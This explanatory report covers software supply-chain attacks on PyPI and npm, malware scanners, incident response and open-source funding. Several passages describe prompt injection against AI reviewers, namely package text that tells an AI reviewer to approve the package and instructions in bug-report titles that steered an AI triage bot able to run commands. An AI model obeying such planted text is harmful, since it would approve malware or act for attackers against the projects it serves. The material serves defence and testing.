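The backdoor in the compression tool xz is the hardest known case for reviewers because the attacker was a trusted maintainer. Lasse Collin had maintained xz largely alone for years when an account named Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

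Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained the backdoor. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, inside compressed files that looked like test data. These attracted no attention because compression tools need damaged and unusual files for their tests. An altered build script extracted the code, and that script was only in the release archive that Linux distributions downloaded. On some systems, the compiled library changed the remote login program so that anyone with a particular key could run commands.

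Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring performance when he noticed that logins were slow and used too much processor time. He traced the problem to a backdoor in xz and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but not their main stable releases.

In principle, a reviewer could have found the altered script by comparing the archive with the repository. But release archives of this type normally include many generated scripts that aren't in the repository, so the reviewer would have had to regenerate them all to find the altered one. A search for binaries would have found the test files, but they came with a plausible explanation from a maintainer in good standing.

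*Trusting code in the wild* (2024) examines whether a contributor's position in the network of Rust developers can show which dependencies need review. This may help against unknown newcomers, but it would have misled reviewers about Jia Tan, who had earned a good reputation through two years of useful work. Cargo-vet has a similar weakness, because it lets a project trust everything a certain person publishes and skip the audits.

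Building from the repository instead of the release archive would have left out the altered script. It would also have helped to treat any file that a build script reads as code, even one in a folder of test data. An equally patient attacker could adapt to both practices, so a team still has to limit what each package can reach.

### How scanners decide

Automated scanners use four main methods, and many products combine several.

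**Rules** check for patterns that a person has written down, such as an installation script that downloads and runs a file. Some rules examine metadata, such as PyPI's check for whether a new project's name resembles a popular one. Rules are fast, and an analyst can see exactly why one raised an alert. But they find only what their authors anticipated, and they often flag legitimate installers.

**Sandboxes** install and import the package on an isolated machine and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. This works on compiled and scrambled code, which rules can't analyze. But a sandbox records only what happens during that run, so it can miss malware that waits for a certain date or for a machine with real credentials.

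**Learned classifiers** are trained on examples of malicious and harmless packages. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reduces each package to several hundred numbers, including how often it calls each of 215 sensitive functions, how random its text looks and whether it runs code at installation. Hundreds of small decision trees turn these numbers into a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless packages.

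**Language models** read the code, or just the changes, and answer questions about them. A model can compare a change with the release notes and explain why the change looks suspicious, which neither rules nor classifiers do well. But rephrasing the question can change its answer.

### Accuracy in tests and on live uploads

Two rates describe a scanner's accuracy. The detection rate is the share of malicious packages it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless packages it flags. The detection rate alone is not enough to judge a scanner, since one that flagged every package would score 100%.

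| Test | Packages | Malicious packages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues, prepared dataset | 3,190 malicious, 3,368 harmless | About 95% | 1% of harmless packages |
| The same classifier design on live uploads, late 2024 | 122,398 releases in 80 days | 69% | 1,210 |
| An improved version, spring 2025 | 91,949 releases in 37 days | 180 of 216 (83%) | 781 |
| The improved version with a stricter threshold | The same releases | About 92 of 216 (43%) | About 81 |
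| *MalGuard*, winter 2024–25 | 64,348 packages | 113, with an unknown number missed | 31 |

The classifier's detection rate fell from 95% on a prepared dataset to 69% on live uploads. Montaruli and colleagues raised it to 83% by adding live packages to the training data. Even that figure may be too high, because the study's 216 malicious releases are only those that somebody eventually identified, and malware that everyone missed counts as harmless.

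On the prepared dataset, the rule-based tool GuardDog caught only 6.6% of malicious packages when the researchers limited its false alarm rate to 1%. That limit is harsh for rules written to be cautious. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites earlier research that found false alarm rates of 15 to 30% in existing PyPI detectors, which left analysts with more than 4,000 false alerts a week.

*MalGuard* (2025) describes another classifier, which did much better on false alarms. Of the 31 harmless packages it flagged, 25 were demonstrations that people had uploaded as tests, and six were pranks. But nobody searched the other 64,000 packages thoroughly for missed malware, so the classifier's detection rate on live uploads is unknown.

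Ryan and colleagues tested 13 language models with five styles of instruction and several settings for randomness. They scored each combination by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are true and equals 1 for a perfect scanner. The models' average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Most combinations caught most of the malware, but in 51% of them the false alerts outnumbered the true ones.

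Adding a few worked examples to the instructions lowered the average F1 from 0.74 to 0.23. One model scored 0 or 1 on the same packages depending only on the randomness setting. A company buying an AI scanner should therefore ask for test results with the exact model and instructions it will use.

This part of the study used only ten malicious and 93 harmless packages. GPT-4.1, the only commercial model tested, made no mistakes in most of its runs, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% could also raise no false alarms in 93 harmless packages. None of the harmless packages had more than 260 lines, and the models read a single file from each package instead of the changes in an update. Stronger models have appeared since, so the averages probably understate what a good model can do now. The test doesn't show how well any model would find a few malicious lines in a 20,000-line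 update.

### Packages written to mislead scanners

Some attackers design packages to look harmless to automated reviewers. *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (The Hacker News, December 2026) described a campaign that had been running since September. The attackers split the malicious functionality across packages from different accounts, so scanning one package at a time revealed only part of it. The code also stayed inactive unless it appeared to be on a developer's machine. A team can counter both tricks by installing its whole lockfile in the sandbox and running the project's own tests there.

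Attackers can also evade classifiers by disguising their malware. When Montaruli and colleagues disguised known malware automatically, the best ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 95% to 24%. Training it on disguised samples brought the rate back to 87%, but only for the kinds of disguise it had seen. Of the 254 malicious packages that their classifiers found on PyPI in late 2024, only about a quarter used any of these disguises.

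A package can also contain text addressed to an AI reviewer. Wes (2026), in *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer*, considers this a growing concern but says it is unknown how often such text has changed a real verdict. The danger is greater if the reviewing model can take actions as well as give an opinion. A model that reads strangers' code should have no credentials and no ability to approve, publish or run anything.

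### Why most alerts can be false

Even if a scanner has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, many of its alerts may be false if malware is rare among the packages it scans.

PyPI receives about 274,000 new projects a year, or 750 a day. Suppose 2,000 of them are malicious. The scanner flags 95% of these, or 1,900, along with 1% of the 272,000 harmless projects, or 2,720. An analyst would have to check 4,620 alerts a year, about 13 a day, and only about 41% of them would be correct.

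The 2,000 is an assumption, because PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 but several reports can concern one project. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that ReversingLabs counted 891 instances of PyPI malware that year. With 891 malicious projects, only about 24% of the alerts would be true. Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026) reports that the amount of malware published on and removed from PyPI has since risen by 60% in a year, which would raise that percentage.

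Updates to established packages are far less likely to be malicious than new projects. If one in 10,000 is malicious, a million updates contain 100 malicious ones. A scanner that catches 95% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 95 malicious updates and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

The spring 2025 field study shows the same effect in practice. About one release in 426 was malicious and the classifier's false-alarm rate was close to 1%, so fewer than one in five of its alerts were true.

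False alarms are a serious problem for a registry but a small one for most companies. A team with 15 updates a month has 180 a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about two false alarms a year. If the team lowered the threshold until the scanner flagged 10% of harmless updates, it would have about 18 to check each year. Montaruli and colleagues tried this setting on 1,596 packages used by a multinational company and got 1.24 false alarms a day, which would take about 25 minutes to review at 20 minutes each.

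A second check makes alerts much more reliable if it uses different evidence. An alert from this scanner multiplies the odds that an update is malicious by 95 (the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate), raising them from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 105. If an independent check of equal accuracy also flags the update, the odds become roughly 1 to 1.1, or a 47% chance of malware. Two scanners that both flag unusual installation scripts aren't independent, so the second alert adds much less evidence. Comparing the files with the repository is a better second check because it doesn't depend on what the code looks like.

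### How PyPI decides what to quarantine

Montaruli and colleagues recount that PyPI tried scanning uploads itself in 2020 and stopped two years later because of false positives. It now relies on outside reports and combines them.

Anyone with a PyPI account can use a "Report project as malware" button. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) explains that the button requires a login so that staff can track reports and prevent abuse. Trusted security researchers, known internally as Observers, can have their scanning systems submit reports directly through an API.

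An administrator who finds a report credible can quarantine the project. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that this hides the project from the index that installers read and stops its owner from changing it, but an administrator can restore it. Previously, the main remedy was deletion, which is almost impossible to undo, so staff had to be sure before acting. Between August and the end of December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one.

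Automatic quarantine is for nights and weekends, when there may be nobody watching. PyPI first proposed quarantining a project after reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one other user. Reports from ordinary users would count as one, however many there were. Under that rule, the 13 user reports about LiteLLM could not have triggered a quarantine without an Observer's report. Without this limit, anybody with a few accounts could take a competitor's package offline. The automatic system was working by March 2026, when it quarantined telnyx, but PyPI had not yet published its final rule.

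Two Observers are more convincing than one if they reach their conclusions separately. If both run similar software, they may make the same mistake.

In the 2024 design, quarantine applied to a whole project, including its older, clean versions. If a company installs directly from PyPI, its builds could therefore fail because of a malicious release it never used. A mirror that stores copies of approved versions avoids this.

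Most decisions still depend on very few people. bernat.tech reports that new PyPI projects rose from about 8,000 a month in December 2024 to 24,000 in April 2026, and malware reports grew 2.5-fold. PyPI still had only one full-time safety and security engineer. PyPI has cut its limit on new projects per uploader from 40 an hour to four a day, which limits mass uploads of new malware but doesn't prevent malicious updates to existing packages. A team that finds malware can save PyPI staff time by reporting the exact file and line.

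### Which updates deserve a person's time

A team that can't read everything should let scanners and the seven-day cooldown handle most updates. A person should spend 20 minutes on any update that shows a warning sign, triggers a scanner or differs from the repository without a known reason. A full reading makes sense for updates in these situations:

- The package will run in a release pipeline or on a machine that can reach model weights.
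- The team wants to install an urgent fix before the cooldown ends.
- A new maintainer published the release, or the project changed how it builds its files.
- The 20-minute check left a question that the maintainers couldn't answer.

Few teams will find 50 hours to review the 20,000-line update. The reviewer can start with the code that runs at installation and import, then read the parts that handle credentials or network connections. The reviewer should note in the audit record which parts nobody read. If most of the package is unread, the team should keep it away from the sensitive machine or buy a reviewed build from a supplier.

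A language model can help a reviewer choose where to start. The reviewer gives it the changes, the file list and the release notes, and asks which lines need a closer look. The models in Ryan and colleagues' study were poor at naming everything a malicious package did. They also missed 75% of misleading package names, which they couldn't recognise without knowing which packages were popular. So a reviewer can use the model's answer to find more lines to check, but shouldn't skip an update because of it.

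### Testing the review with planted samples

A team can't judge its review by counting the malware it has caught, because it may receive none for years. It can plant harmless samples instead. A colleague takes a real update and adds a change that resembles an attack but does no damage:

- a startup file that writes one line to a log;
- an encoded block that decodes to a plain sentence;
- a request to a test server inside the company;
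- a compiled file that isn't in the project's repository;
- a comment that asks an AI reviewer to approve the package.

The colleague puts the samples in a separate test index, never on a public registry, and gives their hashes to the mirror's administrator so that no production machine can install them. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. For each sample, the team records whether the scanner flagged it, whether the reviewer found it and how long that took.

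Small tests can make reviewers seem more reliable than they are. If reviewers find all of ten planted samples, their true miss rate could still be around 26%. If they find all of 30, it is probably below 10%. Teams can combine results from several quarters if the procedure hasn't changed. The samples also need to vary, because reviewers who have seen three planted startup files will look for another.

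The team should also measure false alarms by running the scanner on its last 200 approved updates. If the scanner flags 40 of them, reviewers will soon learn to dismiss its alerts. The team can use the planted samples to check whether reviewers are already doing so.

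## Limiting and repairing the damage of a bad package

Reviewers who miss one planted sample in ten will miss real malware too, so a company should assume that a malicious release will eventually run on its machines. The damage then depends on what the release can access and how quickly staff can shut the attacker out.

### Giving each job only what it needs

Aqua Security, which develops the Trivy scanner, also sells a commercial product that contains it. The product's copy lags behind the public one, and new code passes a security review before it goes in. The product's build system shares no repositories, credentials or signing keys with the project on GitHub. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports no sign that the March attackers reached the product. This is the company's own finding, but the separation makes it plausible.

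An AI developer can separate its own work in a similar way:

| Work | New packages | Credentials | Outside connections | Private model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | After the cooldown | Provider keys with spending limits | Named services | No |
| Tests | From the lockfile | None, or throwaway accounts | None | No |
| Builds | From the lockfile | None | None | No |
| Publishing | None | One short-lived publishing token | The registry | No |
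| Production and large training runs | None, only finished images | Access to that system's own data | Named services | Yes |

Tests run code from many dependencies, so test jobs shouldn't have access to a publishing token. Boost Security counted more than 230 protected settings that LiteLLM's security-test job could access, including PyPI credentials, production database addresses and keys to three large cloud services. Boost found a clean version of Trivy in every run of that job it sampled, so the thieves may have stolen the token elsewhere, but the job still didn't need it. A publishing job should receive a finished file, check its hash and upload it, without running any of the project's code.

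Separate jobs can still affect each other through a shared cache, the route that the Ultralytics attackers used. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, describes this problem in its *Post-mortem* (2026). One of its automated jobs used a Claude model that sorted bug reports and could run commands. Anyone could file a report, so an outsider could put instructions for the model in the report's title. The job had no permission to change the project's code, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which had publishing credentials. Cline removed the AI job and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials.

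### Credentials that expire and open little

Thieves use stolen keys quickly. Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* found that somebody was testing the stolen keys within hours of the Trivy attack and exploring victims' cloud accounts as soon as 24 hours after the theft. A key that expired after an hour would have been useless for most of that exploration.

A short-lived token doesn't help if the attacker uses it at once. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), they took a token from the running release pipeline and did not need a stored npm credential. Even a 15-minute limit on the token, like PyPI's, would have given them enough time.

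Credentials therefore also need narrow permissions, and a pipeline's key should not be able to create users or other keys. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, traced a break-in at the European Commission to an Amazon cloud key stolen through Trivy on 19 March. The key could manage other accounts, and the attackers used it to create a second key for an existing user. The second key would have worked even if the first had expired that evening. The Commission received its first alerts on 24 March and closed off the attackers' access the next day. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, relating to the websites of up to 71 clients inside and outside the Commission.

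People often grant wide permissions for convenience. At Trivy, at least 33 automated jobs used one token that probably gave access to all of the organisation's repositories, according to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026). After a break-in of its own, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced such tokens with a broker, a service that gives each job a short-lived token with narrow permissions.

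### Restricting outgoing connections

Malware that steals credentials has to send them somewhere. Most test and build jobs need to reach only the internal mirror, so a firewall can block all their other connections. This would have blocked connections to the lookalike addresses used by the LiteLLM and Trivy malware. A blocked connection is also a useful warning sign, especially from a job that has never tried to contact an outside server.

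A firewall's list of allowed destinations is weaker when it includes a service that the attacker can use too. If the Trivy malware couldn't reach its own server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the data there. A firewall that allowed GitHub would have let this through. In the version that ran inside pipelines, this fallback needed a user's personal token, because the temporary token that GitHub gives each job can't create repositories. Keeping personal tokens out of pipelines therefore blocks this route even when the firewall allows GitHub.

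DNS lookups need the same restriction, since the torchtriton malware sent data out through them. The company's DNS server should resolve only names on the list.

### Keeping model weights away from new packages

A machine that holds private weights should not install packages. Another machine can build a container image from an approved lockfile. After the team has tested the image, the machine with the weights runs it by digest. A researcher who wants a new library has to wait for a new image, but can try the library on a public model in the meantime.

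The approved image could still contain malware, so limiting outgoing traffic matters here too. A 600-gigabyte model takes 80 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection and more than five days over one capped at 10 megabits per second. A research cluster that sends out only logs and test scores can work at the lower speed, which gives staff time to notice the copying. The cap doesn't protect small secrets such as a file of keys, which takes only a moment to copy.

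### The same credential stealer in two places

Suppose a package carries a credential stealer like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8, but without the bug that crashed victims' machines. One copy is installed on an engineer's laptop, which holds a two-year-old cloud key with administrator rights. Another is installed in a container that a script creates for one test run. The container holds no secrets and can reach the mirror but nothing outside the company.

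| Stage | Laptop | Disposable container |
|---|---|---|
| The malware starts | When Python next starts | When Python next starts |
| It searches for secrets | Finds the cloud key, login keys and a GitHub token | Finds the project's code and test data |
| It sends them out | Succeeds | Fails and triggers an alarm |
| It tries to stay | Can install a program that survives a restart | Disappears with the container |
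| The attacker's next move | Tests the cloud key within hours | None |
| The repair | Rebuild the laptop, replace every key and search weeks of cloud logs | Delete the container and its output, and correct the lockfile |

The container gives this protection only if nobody has weakened it. Engineers sometimes give a container access to their home folder for convenience, which lets malware inside it read the keys stored there. Many cloud machines can also request credentials from an internal address, as the Trivy malware tried to do, so the container must not be able to reach that address. A container also shares its host's kernel, and a flaw there could let malware out. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier for code that the team distrusts.

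### Responding in order

The first message to staff should tell them not to revoke anything yet. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* (2026), by the software company Infinum, describes malware from the May attacks that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's home folder if somebody had revoked it. Infinum warned all its engineers before it began looking for infected machines.

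The response can then follow these steps:

1. Block the version at the mirror, delete the stored copy and pause the company's own releases. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) warns that malicious files may linger in caches after the project removes them.
2. Find every machine that fetched or ran the version. Search the mirror's logs, saved job records and SBOMs, then scan all the company's computers centrally. CircleCI's *Reminder* (2026) about LiteLLM adds container images built while the malware was available.
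3. Save the evidence. Copy pipeline, cloud and GitHub logs to a separate account, because Wiz saw attackers delete the logs of jobs they had run. FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) also asks victims to keep a list of exposed credentials and any ransom messages.
4. Disconnect the affected machines from the network but leave them switched on, then copy their memory and disks. Another person can do this during step 3, since isolation shouldn't wait for the logs.
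5. Rebuild the machines from a clean image and clear their package caches. Uninstalling the package leaves behind anything the malware added. On developers' machines, malicious Trivy installed a background program that could download more malware later.
6. Revoke every credential that the malware could have reached, working from a clean machine. Give the replacements only to rebuilt machines.
7. Check whether the attackers altered the company's own releases.
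8. Tell users which versions and dates are affected, and what they should do.

Disconnecting a machine is safe even if it has the token-watching malware. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, examined a later version of the malware in packages from keyv, a JavaScript caching library. This version reacted only when GitHub rejected the token, and a disconnected machine gets no answer from GitHub. Marinho also found that the malware could start when a person or an AI agent merely opened the project's source folder, so the search in step 2 can't be limited to machines that installed the package.

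Marinho advises cleaning infected machines before touching any credential, but if a team can't find them all quickly, waiting gives thieves more time to use the keys. In both attacks the malware watched only the GitHub token, so revoking a cloud key would not have triggered it. Another version could watch cloud keys too. Even so, the team should immediately revoke any key that opens customer data or model weights, because the company can restore a home folder from a backup but can't undo a theft.

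### Checking releases and warning users

After an unauthorised release in February 2026, Cline checked everything it had published in the previous eight weeks. It matched each version of its editor extensions to a tag in the repository and a recorded release job. For npm releases, it also compared every file with the source code. In a larger check, Grafana Labs scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and carried out 2,300 reviews of changes in a single critical repository.

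Signing certificates complicate the repair. On 31 March 2026, a job that signed OpenAI's Mac applications ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. Revoking the old certificate immediately could have stopped people from installing genuine OpenAI applications, so OpenAI worked with Apple to block approval of new software signed with it and gave users about a month to update.

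The TanStack malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices in May, and the company had to replace its certificates again. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company had been introducing a package cooldown since the Axios attack, but those two devices did not yet have the new settings.

A company also needs a way to warn users that doesn't depend on the accounts under attack. During the March LiteLLM attack, a researcher reported the malware publicly on the project's GitHub page. Boost Security found that the attackers closed the report 61 minutes later from a maintainer's account, and that 293 of the report's 334 comments were spam.

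### Why changing credentials fails

The attackers first stole a Trivy token in late February. The team changed its credentials on 1 March, but Aqua Security later called that work "not fully comprehensive". According to GitHub's advisory, the team spread the changes over a few days instead of revoking everything at once. An attacker who still had one working token could have used it to read the new secrets as the team added them.

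Proulx credits the researcher Adnan Khan with finding signs that the team had replaced the main token. Six scheduled jobs in a row failed around 28 February, and then the jobs worked again. This is consistent with the advisory, which says only that the attackers could have stolen the replacement. Proulx, writing the day after the March attack, called it an open question how the attackers had got back in. Microsoft (2026) also attributes the attack to access left over from the earlier incident.

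The attackers returned again on 22 March, three days after the malicious release. They used separately stolen credentials to publish two infected container images, and they also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

The TanStack malware ran on Grafana Labs' build machines on 11 May, and staff quickly replaced many credentials. Grafana Labs explained in an early update that they missed one token because they had wrongly judged that the job that used it was unaffected. Three days later the attackers used that token to start copying all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

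Cline deleted the wrong token. Its npm management page then showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. Somebody used it eight days later to publish the unauthorised release, which installed only a harmless program.

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking all credentials at once before issuing any replacements. This stops every job that uses them, which is presumably why teams prefer to change them one at a time. A current list of credentials shortens the interruption. For each credential, it should include the jobs that use it, the person who can revoke it and a command that tests whether it still works. After revoking a credential, the team should test that it no longer works, as Cline now does. The team should also look for keys that the attackers created, like the second key at the European Commission.

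### Measuring readiness

Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives a detailed timeline that other companies can compare with their own response times. No study has tested the targets below, which are judgements based on how quickly thieves used the keys stolen through Trivy.

| Measure | A real case | Suggested target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to name every machine that ran a given version | – | 1 hour |
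| From the first warning to a confirmed break-in | Grafana Labs: 9 h 9 min | 2 hours |
| From confirmation to suspending all credentials known to be affected | Grafana Labs: 1 h 54 min | 1 hour |
| From confirmation to dealing with the last credential that might be affected | Grafana Labs: 29 h 44 min | 12 hours |
| From the theft of a cloud key to the first alert | European Commission: 5 days | 1 day |
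| Share of machines with the cooldown and other protective settings | OpenAI: missing on both infected devices | All, apart from listed exceptions |

A drill can measure most of these. Infinum found no infected machines in May, but reported that it learned things from the response that a discussion exercise doesn't teach. A useful drill therefore has people search real machines and revoke working credentials.

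The organiser writes a harmless package and puts it on an internal test index. A week before the drill, the organiser installs one version of it in six places: a laptop in daily use, a laptop that will be switched off, a pipeline job that ends within minutes, a container image, a forgotten environment on a research server, and a project that receives it as a transitive dependency. Each place also gets a working credential for a test account that holds nothing valuable. One of these credentials is missing from the company's list.

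On a day the team doesn't know in advance, the organiser declares the version malicious and starts a timer. The team warns the engineers, blocks the version, searches for it and saves the logs. It isolates and rebuilds one laptop, revokes the six credentials and drafts a notice to users. The organiser then tries to install the blocked version from several machines and to log in with each old credential.

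The score should put completeness ahead of speed. A team that finds all six credentials in 90 minutes has done better than one that finds five in 20 minutes, because the thieves who targeted Grafana Labs needed only one missed token.

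## Who pays for open-source security

Mirrors, reviews and drills mainly protect the company that pays for them, while money spent on making PyPI or LiteLLM safer protects everyone who uses them, including competitors who gave nothing. Economists call this kind of shared security a public good because one user's benefit doesn't reduce another's and nobody can exclude those who don't pay. Users tend to spend too little on public goods, even when they would all gain by spending more.

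### Why each user waits for the others

Suppose 1,000 companies depend on one package. A malicious release would cost each of them $50,000, and there is a 2% chance of one each year. A security engineer for the project would cost $100,000 a year and halve that chance. The engineer's work is worth $500 a year to each company (1% of $50,000), or $500,000 to all of them together.

A company that paid for the engineer by itself would spend $100,000 to save $500. If all 1,000 companies split the cost, each would pay $100 and come out $400 ahead. But a company that withheld its $100 would lose only 50 cents in savings, because the project would lose only a thousandth of the engineer's work. Each company therefore does better by not paying, whatever the others do, so the project never gets the engineer.

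One very large user can change the result. A cloud provider that stood to lose $12 million would gain $120,000 from the engineer's work, so it would pay the whole salary and the other companies would benefit for free. This may be why a few huge technology companies keep appearing on donor lists. Even they have no reason to pay for all the security work worth funding. A second engineer at the same salary who cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $250,000 to the 1,000 companies together and $60,000 to the cloud provider, but no single company would gain enough to pay the salary alone.

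In practice, companies also contribute to open source to improve their reputation, recruit programmers or influence a project. These motives give them more reason to support famous projects than obscure transitive dependencies.

### What open source is worth and what companies spend on it

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimated that writing the world's widely used open-source code once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses the code had to write its own copy, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much.

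The larger figure overstates what the world would lose without open source, because vendors would write the code and sell it to many customers, so companies wouldn't each write their own copy. The smaller figure leaves out maintenance, which continues for as long as people use the software.

The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, gives the best-known estimate of spending on open source. It puts contributions from organisations worldwide at about $7.7 billion a year, extrapolated from a survey, with 86% of that in the working time of employees and contractors. Most of that time presumably goes into features and fixes the employers need, and only some into security.

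These estimates show that open source is a bargain, but how much more to spend on its security depends on how much harm the next million dollars would prevent, which nobody has measured well.

### The present payers

Far less money is set aside specifically for shared security and maintenance. The table lists the main funders and the 2025 offer from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research.

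| Payer | Sum | Date | Purpose or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund | Over €23.5 million for more than 60 technologies | 2022 to late 2024 | Free licence; no other public money for the same work |
| US National Science Foundation | $1.5 million offered to the Python Software Foundation | 2025, never paid | No diversity programmes anywhere in the organisation |
| Alpha-Omega | Over $20 million in more than 70 grants | 2022 to March 2026 | Security of open-source projects and registries |
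| Seven AI and cloud organisations | $12.5 million | 17 March 2026 | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money |
| Anthropic, to the Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years | January 2026 | Mainly security, with some for core work |
| Anthropic, to the Apache Software Foundation | $1.5 million | 7 April 2026 | Infrastructure, security and community |

**Germany.** The German government started the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 and later made it part of a new Sovereign Tech Agency. *The Sovereign Tech Fund*, by the agency's leaders, Groh and Krakenbürger, gives the total in the table and describes other programmes, including fellowships for maintainers. The fund commissions specific work and pays as projects reach agreed milestones, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU portal for public administrations. PyPI received €1,056,672, according to PrivacyTools' *Sovereign Tech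 Agency*.

The Sovereign Tech Fund's *Applications Open* requires each application to propose at least €50,000 of work. By late 2024, the fund had received 500 applications for a total of €114 million, nearly five times what it had made available, according to heise online's *More than funding*. The German parliament's budget committee then voted for almost €29 million for 2025, of which the fund itself would get about €18.4 million, according to heise online's *Budget 2025*.

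Campaigners want the European Union to set up a larger version of the German fund. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) calls for at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year. That figure comes from a feasibility study, *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure* (Gates, Tridgell and colleagues), which GitHub partly funded. GitHub isn't a neutral sponsor, because it hosts many of the projects that would benefit, but that doesn't make the figure wrong.

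In its June 2026 open source strategy, the European Commission promised an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to pay for the upkeep and security of essential components. It admitted that the €800 million for open source in the EU's current long-term budget lacked a focus on keeping projects going. The Commission also plans to list the most exposed dependencies and support mirrors of critical packages. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, welcomed the plan. By its count, the Commission hopes to mobilise €2 billion over seven years, but this covers more than maintenance, and much of the plan still depends on new laws.

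A pilot fund has already begun. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) announced it in April as a joint project of Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and a consortium of European governments. The agency and the EU share the cost. The agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, which closed on 30 November 2026, asked developers worldwide which technologies need help. Naming a project in the survey didn't count as applying for money.

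The US National Science Foundation runs the Safety, Security, and Privacy of Open-Source Ecosystems (Safe-OSE) programme, which, according to heise online's *Python Software Foundation*, aims to strengthen open-source ecosystems against attacks. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source code. In August 2025 it awarded $8.5 million to the top three teams. The contest produced useful tools, but maintainers still need time to use them.

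**Companies.** Alpha-Omega, a grant-making project at the Linux Foundation, began in 2022 with money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, AWS. It pays the salary of PyPI's safety and security engineer, Mike Fiedler. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the $12.5 million pledge from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS described its contribution as an additional $2.5 million.

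The pledge is meant to help maintainers handle a flood of vulnerability reports, many from automated systems. Some donors sell the AI models that make such reports easy to produce. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". Maintainers also need people and tools to sort the reports.

Anthropic has made separate gifts to two foundations. One went to the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which runs the infrastructure for many widely used projects. The other went to the Python Software Foundation (PSF), the nonprofit that runs PyPI. Before receiving Anthropic's gift, the PSF had turned down the same amount from the American government.

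### The grant the PSF turned down

The PSF applied to Safe-OSE in January 2025. It planned to scan every PyPI upload automatically, using patterns learned from known malware, according to Particle.news' *Python Foundation Declines $1.5 Million NSF Grant Over Anti-DEI Contract Terms*. Other registries could have adapted the results. After several rounds of review, the NSF recommended the project for funding.

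The agreement then required the PSF to affirm that it would not "operate any programs that advance or promote DEI", as quoted in *27th October 2025* (Willison, 2025). DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) covers work such as supporting underrepresented groups in a profession. The condition applied to everything the PSF did during the grant, including work that used no government money. The NSF could also demand back money it had already paid.

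SQ Magazine gives a longer version of the clause that ends "in violation of Federal anti discrimination laws". A lawyer might argue that the promise therefore covered only illegal programmes. But if the government disagreed, the PSF might have had to return money it had already spent. Its annual budget was less than $6 million, so a demand for $1.5 million could have done serious damage.

The Python Software Foundation's board voted unanimously to withdraw the grant proposal. *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal to US government grant* explains that the foundation couldn't make the promise because its mission includes helping a "diverse and international community" of programmers to grow.

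Slashdot's *Python Foundation Donations Surge After Rejecting Grant* reported that the PSF received more than $157,000 in donations within days, including the $99 annual fees of 295 new members. That was about a tenth of the grant, and the PSF's executive director, Deb Nicholson, acknowledged that it didn't close the gap.

Less than three months after the withdrawal, Anthropic gave the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million. Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* describes plans to collect known malware and use it to help design tools that review every upload to PyPI. This work closely resembles the project the grant would have funded. The gift doesn't fully replace the grant, because the foundation will also use it for core work such as running PyPI, developing the Python language and making community grants.

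The PSF was lucky that it runs software every AI company needs and that its refusal made international news. A small project that turned down a grant for similar reasons would be unlikely to find another $1.5 million.

### Five ways to pay

Governments and companies can pay for shared security in several ways, which differ mostly in who decides what to buy and how long the money lasts.

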